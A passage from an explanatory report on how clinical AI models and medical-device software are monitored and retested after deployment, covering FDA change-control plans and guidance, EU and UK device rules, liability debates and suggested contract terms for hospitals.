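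Hospitals see new patients every day, so a developer can replace most of its test cases each time it revalidates a model. It can also have a separate team hold the answers and record how many versions of the model have been tested. Test cases for rare conditions are harder to replace, because even fifty hospitals together may see only 30 cases of an unusual cancer in a year. The developer will have to reuse those cases, and it should treat a small improvement on them as luck until results from new patients confirm it.

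## Who must retest a model, and who should

Developers that monitor, retest and correct their models often do so by choice. In the US, no general rule requires them to revalidate clinical AI on a fixed schedule. European and British device law requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence while a product is in use, but largely lets them choose the method. Hospitals, doctors and device makers mostly think someone else should monitor, retest and correct the models.

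### What US device makers owe after a sale

The FDA oversees AI software only if it counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service, every device maker must report adverse events and run a quality system, a set of procedures for designing and making the product. These duties work better for a machine that visibly breaks than for a risk score that gradually misses more patients, because staff may see no event to report.

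*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023 and found adverse event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices that used the same route to market. This may be because AI devices are safer, since software cannot directly cause physical injuries such as burns or punctures, or because their errors may be harder to notice.

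The FDA's public database of adverse events cannot answer the question. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined its entries for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Many details were missing, and others were inaccurate, vague or misleading. The database also has no information about the patients whose data were used to train and validate a model, which the study describes as one of the most significant sources of risk.

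### Permission to update

Device law used to discourage developers from updating AI models. Because the FDA expects a device to stay largely the same, a developer often had to file a new application if it changed its model, but not if it left the model alone while the patients changed. Congress eased the rules on updates in 2022 by authorising the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a developer describes future changes as part of an application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

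The FDA issued its final guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts of a PCCP. The last column below shows a hypothetical PCCP for the example deterioration score.

| Part | What the developer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, whether it is automatic or manual, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | Recalibrate the predicted risks separately at each hospital, at most twice a year |
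| Modification protocol | How the developer will collect data, retrain, test, release and monitor | Test on new cases from ten hospitals, release only if sensitivity is at least 75%, and restore the old version if alerts jump by a third |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, including bias | Fewer false alerts, but possibly more missed patients over 80 |

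The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. In the guidance's examples, a developer may retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. A developer may also extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones if their cameras are good enough, but may not turn it from a tool for clinicians into one for patients. Making a change that fails the plan's tests requires a new application, and departing from the plan can put the device in breach of federal law.

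A PCCP allows a developer to update its model but doesn't generally require it to. If deterioration became rarer, as in the earlier example of fifty hospitals, the developer could use the plan in the table to recalibrate the score without asking the FDA. It could also do nothing, because the plan only describes how to make a change. Developers don't have to have a plan at all. A developer can include a trigger for retraining in its plan, and the FDA might hold the developer to it, but developers have little commercial reason to include one.

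Plans can also help hospitals keep track of updates. The FDA may require the labelling to state that a device has a PCCP and, after each update, what changed, what evidence supports the change, and which inputs and outputs it affects. Each new version also needs a new device identifier, which would help a hospital work out which version missed a patient.

A company can seek clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the comparison is with the device as it was before any planned changes. Improvements made under the plan therefore don't raise the standard for competitors until the FDA clears a later version.

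The guidance also allows automatic updates, which deserve more caution. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* warns that a model that learns continuously can adapt to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Its constant changes also make it hard to reproduce the version that made a particular error.

### Draft guidance and the 9% figure

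In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including how to monitor them after launch. It is still a draft, but in April 2026 Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to finalise it (MedTech Dive, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has now made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. Finalising its guidance on pulse oximeters, whose errors can make a risk score less accurate, is on the second-tier list. Even final guidance normally gives only recommendations.

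Public documents contain few signs that device makers plan to monitor their products. As noted earlier, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* reports that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a plan for surveillance after launch. That figure comes from a review that Muralidharan and colleagues published in October 2024, before the draft lifecycle guidance and the final PCCP guidance came out. The review was about gaps in reporting, and a company may have a plan that it never published. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little hospitals could find out in 2024 than of how many developers were monitoring their models. It also does not cover software that the FDA does not review.

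In September 2025 the FDA requested practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in everyday use, including which metrics and data sources to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after launch. That request was sensible, because the FDA can block a device from entering the market but has much less control over how closely the maker monitors it afterwards.

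### Generative devices

The FDA had apparently not authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about how it might regulate such devices, and invited comments until 19 October. According to its web page, the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

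MedTech Dive reports that the paper would make device manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several options, including repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of output, and monitoring for drift.

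A developer would need more than one of these, because repeated benchmarks can reveal a change in the model but not in how clinicians use it.

The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to a foundation model that another company owns. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover both the manufacturer's product and the underlying model. The options for handling changes to a device range from noting them in the manufacturer's own records to getting FDA authorisation in advance, and include PCCPs.

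Another idea is a voluntary "master file", in which a foundation model's supplier gives the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their applications. This could spare the FDA from examining the same model many times. It would help device makers less, because they might still not see the information and would need to hear about each update in time to test it.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a gap in the quality rules for devices. Manufacturers must verify a product again after a design change, but a generative device's performance can drift without one. The performance of a risk score with a fixed formula can also drift when the patients change, which does not count as a design change.

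### Trading review for monitoring

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this, because no test before launch can cover every question that users will ask a chatbot, and the most relevant evidence comes from real use.

But monitoring finds errors after they have reached patients. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1% of discharge summaries, and fifty hospitals each use it for 10,000 summaries a year. In the first three months, it would write 1,250 summaries with a serious error. Clinicians who carefully checked 300 summaries before launch would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for tests that a developer could have done in a few weeks, though it is a good one when nobody can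 do the tests in advance.

The FDA might not make the trade anyway. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed data from after launch to answer some remaining questions about a device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks the monitoring proposals, unlike most of the proposals for testing before launch, may require new legal powers. If Congress did not provide them, the FDA could end up with weaker review and no reliable way to enforce the monitoring.

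A different proposal would reduce review for ordinary image classifiers. US law lets companies petition the FDA to exempt a type of moderate-risk device from premarket notification, the review that most AI devices go through. The Congressional Research Service reports that such an exemption had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device.

An exemption would let developers release better versions sooner. But a PCCP is part of a premarket application, so an exempt device would have no plan for the FDA to authorise. An exemption makes sense only with firm conditions, such as a retest by a set date and published results. Without them, hospitals would lose the FDA's check before launch and have no later check to replace it.

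AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative devices and avoid post-launch monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AdvaMed has a point that monitoring should depend on risk, since software that sharpens images probably doesn't need the same retests as software that sets the order in which radiologists read scans. But a product's risk can rise after launch as hospitals rely on it more, so a developer has to collect at least some evidence to know that the risk is still low.

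### Software that the FDA does not review

Many of the tools hospitals use most are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for hospital administration and electronic patient records. It also excluded some decision-support software that gives recommendations to professionals, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for those recommendations. Software that analyses a medical image does not qualify for this exclusion.

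| Tool | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks for fractures on X-rays | Device | It analyses an image |
| Risk score with a formula that doctors can check | May be outside FDA review | Doctors can review the basis for its advice |
| Risk score with a secret formula | Harder to exclude | Doctors cannot review the basis |
| Software that drafts visit notes | Often outside FDA review | It produces records for a clinician to edit |

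It can be hard to tell whether a product counts as a device. The developer often makes the first judgement, and the answer depends on the product's intended use as well as its technology. MedTech Dive reports that in January 2026 the FDA changed two guidance documents without warning and exempted some additional wellness features and decision-support tools.

The independent-review test also assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. But a doctor can follow a score's arithmetic without knowing that its predicted risks are twice the real ones, so a readable formula is a weak reason to skip a retest.

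For tools that come with certified record software, a separate federal rule required developers to manage risks and keep their information up to date, but HTI-5 removes those duties on 28 December 2026. After that, if a hospital uses a risk score outside FDA review, its contract may be the only way to make the developer retest the score.

### Europe and Britain

EU law puts a more active duty on developers. Under the Medical Device Regulation (2017), manufacturers must systematically collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. They must use the results to update their assessment of its benefits and risks, and correct the device where necessary. For devices above the lowest risk class, they must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa and every year for classes IIb and III. Much diagnostic software is in class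 IIa or higher.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that aren't serious enough to report individually, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This could catch a steady increase in false alarms, but only if hospitals record them as incidents. The law doesn't require manufacturers to test their models on a set number of new cases with known outcomes. A company could write a thorough safety report about complaints and published studies and still not know its model's current sensitivity.

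The EU's AI Act (2024) will add duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers will have to keep a monitoring plan and collect performance data throughout the system's life, though they can build this into their existing device monitoring. Hospitals will have to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, inform the developer and suspend use.

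They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to compare most predictions with outcomes. The British monitoring trial described earlier kept its raw data for 30 days, which is too short for that.

The AI Act also has a provision similar to a PCCP. A major change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the developer specified them at the first assessment. Like a PCCP, the provision allows the developer to make these changes but does not require them by a certain date.

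An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later date to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The device regulation's own monitoring duties apply in the meantime.

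In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. England's health service also has two safety standards for health software. Under DCB0129, the developer identifies what could go wrong with the product and explains how it has reduced each risk. Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for its own use of the product. Both the developer and the hospital must appoint a clinician to oversee this work.

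If a developer's file lists "model misses patients over 80" as a hazard, the hospital has to work out how this affects its wards, for instance whether nurses will treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. It may then tell staff to keep checking these patients by hand.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* recommends a similar division and compares monitoring after launch to US hospitals' regular reviews of their doctors. It says that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative tools. But the division leaves a gap, because a developer can track drift only if hospitals send it data, and a hospital can judge a new hazard only if it has discovered the hazard or the developer has reported it.

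Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI during 2026 to monitoring it in real-world use. He expects this to benefit patients and developers only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone pays for it.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Liability also affects who retests a model, because a company that may have to pay for patients its model missed has a reason to look for them. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a brief on liability that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that use clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the brief's main argument that doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development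 and use is outside their control.

The earlier experiments with a biased model and with drafted discharge documents support that argument. A legal rule that relies on doctors to catch every error requires something they have not managed in tests.

Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

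The AMA represents the doctors its proposal would protect, but the part about products doctors are required to use is persuasive, because a doctor who cannot switch off a tool has little control over its risks. A broad exemption would be harder to justify. It could weaken doctors' reason to read a drafted note before signing it, and they can most easily catch some errors, such as a dose the patient obviously does not take.

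Bettelheim reports, however, that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. A 2026 resolution for the AMA's hospital medical staff section quotes a similar call for standards to keep developers' tools reliable after development.

The hospitals' argument is strong for faults inside the model but weaker for outcomes, since a hospital can count the deteriorating patients the score missed without access to the formula. Hospitals also make decisions that change a model's results, such as setting the alert threshold or muting repeat alerts.

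Existing contracts can defeat all these arguments. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved software for screening people for heart problems. Its developer was not liable because the licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal costs or damages. A hospital that signs one in a vendor's favour may pay for an error that only the vendor could have found.

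Patients may struggle to win a case against anyone. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that they could find it hard to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. The companies and hospitals might also blame one another. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, is more optimistic. He told Bettelheim that courts around the US are concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do.

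Even if Hilbert is right, a lawsuit is a slow way to get a model retested. It usually starts with an injury that someone has noticed, and a score that misses one more patient a week causes few injuries that anyone notices. Liability should make developers more careful about flaws that a court could trace to them, but it will do less about a gradual decline that neither side has measured.

### Developers, hospitals or an outside body

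Developers are in the best position to do most of the retesting. They control the model, can rerun old versions, can combine data from many sites and can correct the flaws they find. Suppose a proper retest takes 400 hours of specialist work and a short local check takes 20. Full retests at fifty hospitals would take 20,000 hours, whereas one full retest by the developer and a local check at each hospital would take 1,400.

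The drawback is that the developer would be grading its own product and could bias the result without inventing any data. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 75%, the true figure is 74% at all fifty hospitals, and each hospital contributes 100 deteriorating patients. Chance alone will make some hospitals look worse. If the developer sees the results and then excludes the ten lowest hospitals, citing data problems, the measured sensitivity of the other forty will be about 75.5%, and the model will pass.

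The developer might sincerely believe that the data had problems, but it would naturally look harder for faults in disappointing results than in good ones. Independent control over the sample is therefore more useful than a general promise of honesty. Someone other than the developer can set the list of hospitals, and the reasons for excluding one, before anybody sees the results.

Developers also tend to lack data on patient outcomes. A vendor may know that its software flagged a scan but not that the patient had a biopsy three weeks later at another hospital. It could spend heavily on monitoring the software's inputs and outputs and still not know how many cases the software missed.

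Hospitals have better access to outcomes, know when they have changed a scanner or a treatment, and care for the patients who would be harmed. But at a deterioration rate of 2%, the example hospital would need more than two years to collect enough cases for the retest described in the previous section. Many hospitals also lack the staff to do it, and those they have may each assume that someone else is responsible.

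A hospital isn't neutral either. It may have spent years installing a product and training staff to use it, and a bad test result would create a record that a patient's lawyer could request. Hospitals should still do local checks, as supporters of recurring local validation recommend, but most could not do all the retesting themselves.

An outside body has less to gain from a good result. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety organisation ECRI, said in November 2026 that ECRI has an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

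Regular measurement at many hospitals could supply the error rates that ECRI's network for reporting AI problems can't. So far, ECRI has only a contract to develop a method, and is far from retesting 1,450 authorised devices. The FDA's involvement also does little for tools that are not devices.

Outside testers need access to data and funding. To test a model, ECRI or a university would need its predictions, its version history and the patients' outcomes, which means agreements with both the vendor and the hospitals. If vendors choose and pay the tester, they may favour a lenient one. EU device law has a similar problem, because manufacturers pay the private organisations that assess most of their higher-risk products, although governments supervise those organisations. The conflict would be smaller if all vendors paid a fee and the regulator assigned the tester.

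In its discussion paper, the FDA considers using qualified outside organisations to maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or judge outputs, according to Arnold & Porter. That proposal concerns tests before launch, but the same organisations could keep private cases for later retests. This would address the risk of a developer fitting its model to cases it has used too often.

The developer should probably run and pay for the retest, while an outside body should set the sample and limits and check the result. The hospital would supply outcomes, test its own threshold and keep the power to switch the model off. Each party would then do the work it has the information to do, and the developer could not decide alone whether its product had passed. This arrangement costs more than leaving everything to the developer, and for a low-risk tool an occasional outside audit may be enough.

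### Contract terms that would secure a retest

A hospital can get much of this without new laws by writing the duties into the contract when it buys or renews a product, which is when it has the most bargaining power. The figures in these terms are examples that a hospital would have to adapt to the tool and its risks.

| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Timing | A retest every year, and within 60 days of a serious alarm or a major change in patients, equipment or treatment |
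| Test cases | Recent patients, including some the model did not flag, from a list of hospitals fixed in advance |
| Limits | Minimum sensitivity and PPV, an acceptable range for calibration, and results for named subgroups |
| Data | Predictions and version numbers kept until outcomes arrive, and the hospital's own results returned to it |
| Updates | Thirty days' notice, test results and expected alert numbers, including for changes to a foundation model |
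| Independent checks | A right to have an outside expert test the model and to publish the results |
| Failure | A deadline for correction, the right to suspend use without a penalty, and access to the previous version |
| Liability | Insurance, and no duty on the hospital to cover harm from faults in the vendor's model or from missed retests |

The contract should specify when the developer must report retest results and what happens if it misses the deadline. A duty to "monitor performance as appropriate" would be almost impossible to enforce, but anyone can check whether a report due on 1 March has arrived. If the report is 30 days late, the hospital could stop paying the licence fee until it receives the results. That would give the developer a reason to finish the retest even if no patient has complained.

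The hospital must send the developer outcomes, or at least totals, by an agreed date, and report any new scanners, laboratory kits and coding rules. Otherwise the developer could fairly blame a late or misleading retest on missing data. Alerts can also change outcomes, so the contract should allow for this, for instance by requiring a record of which alerts staff acted on.

The hospital also has to decide who can use its right to suspend the model. Schabacker urged buyers to settle this before they introduce a tool. One person may need to override a single output at night, another to switch the tool off across a ward, and a third to decide it is safe to use again. If the contract requires human review of every output, the hospital should check how often reviewers catch important errors, because a reviewer could meet that requirement with a quick glance at an X-ray.

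Schabacker also advised buyers to ask who else uses a device and whether those hospitals are comparable. If a similar hospital has already tested the model on patients over 80, the buyer can ask for the results and focus its own tests on another group or on its local threshold.

A small hospital will find it hard to win these terms from a large vendor, especially the company that supplies its record system, because it can't credibly threaten to replace the whole system over one risk score. Hospitals have more leverage if they negotiate through a hospital group or purchasing organisation, which could also share the cost of an outside tester. Vendors might prefer this too, since one set of limits for fifty hospitals is easier to meet than fifty different sets.
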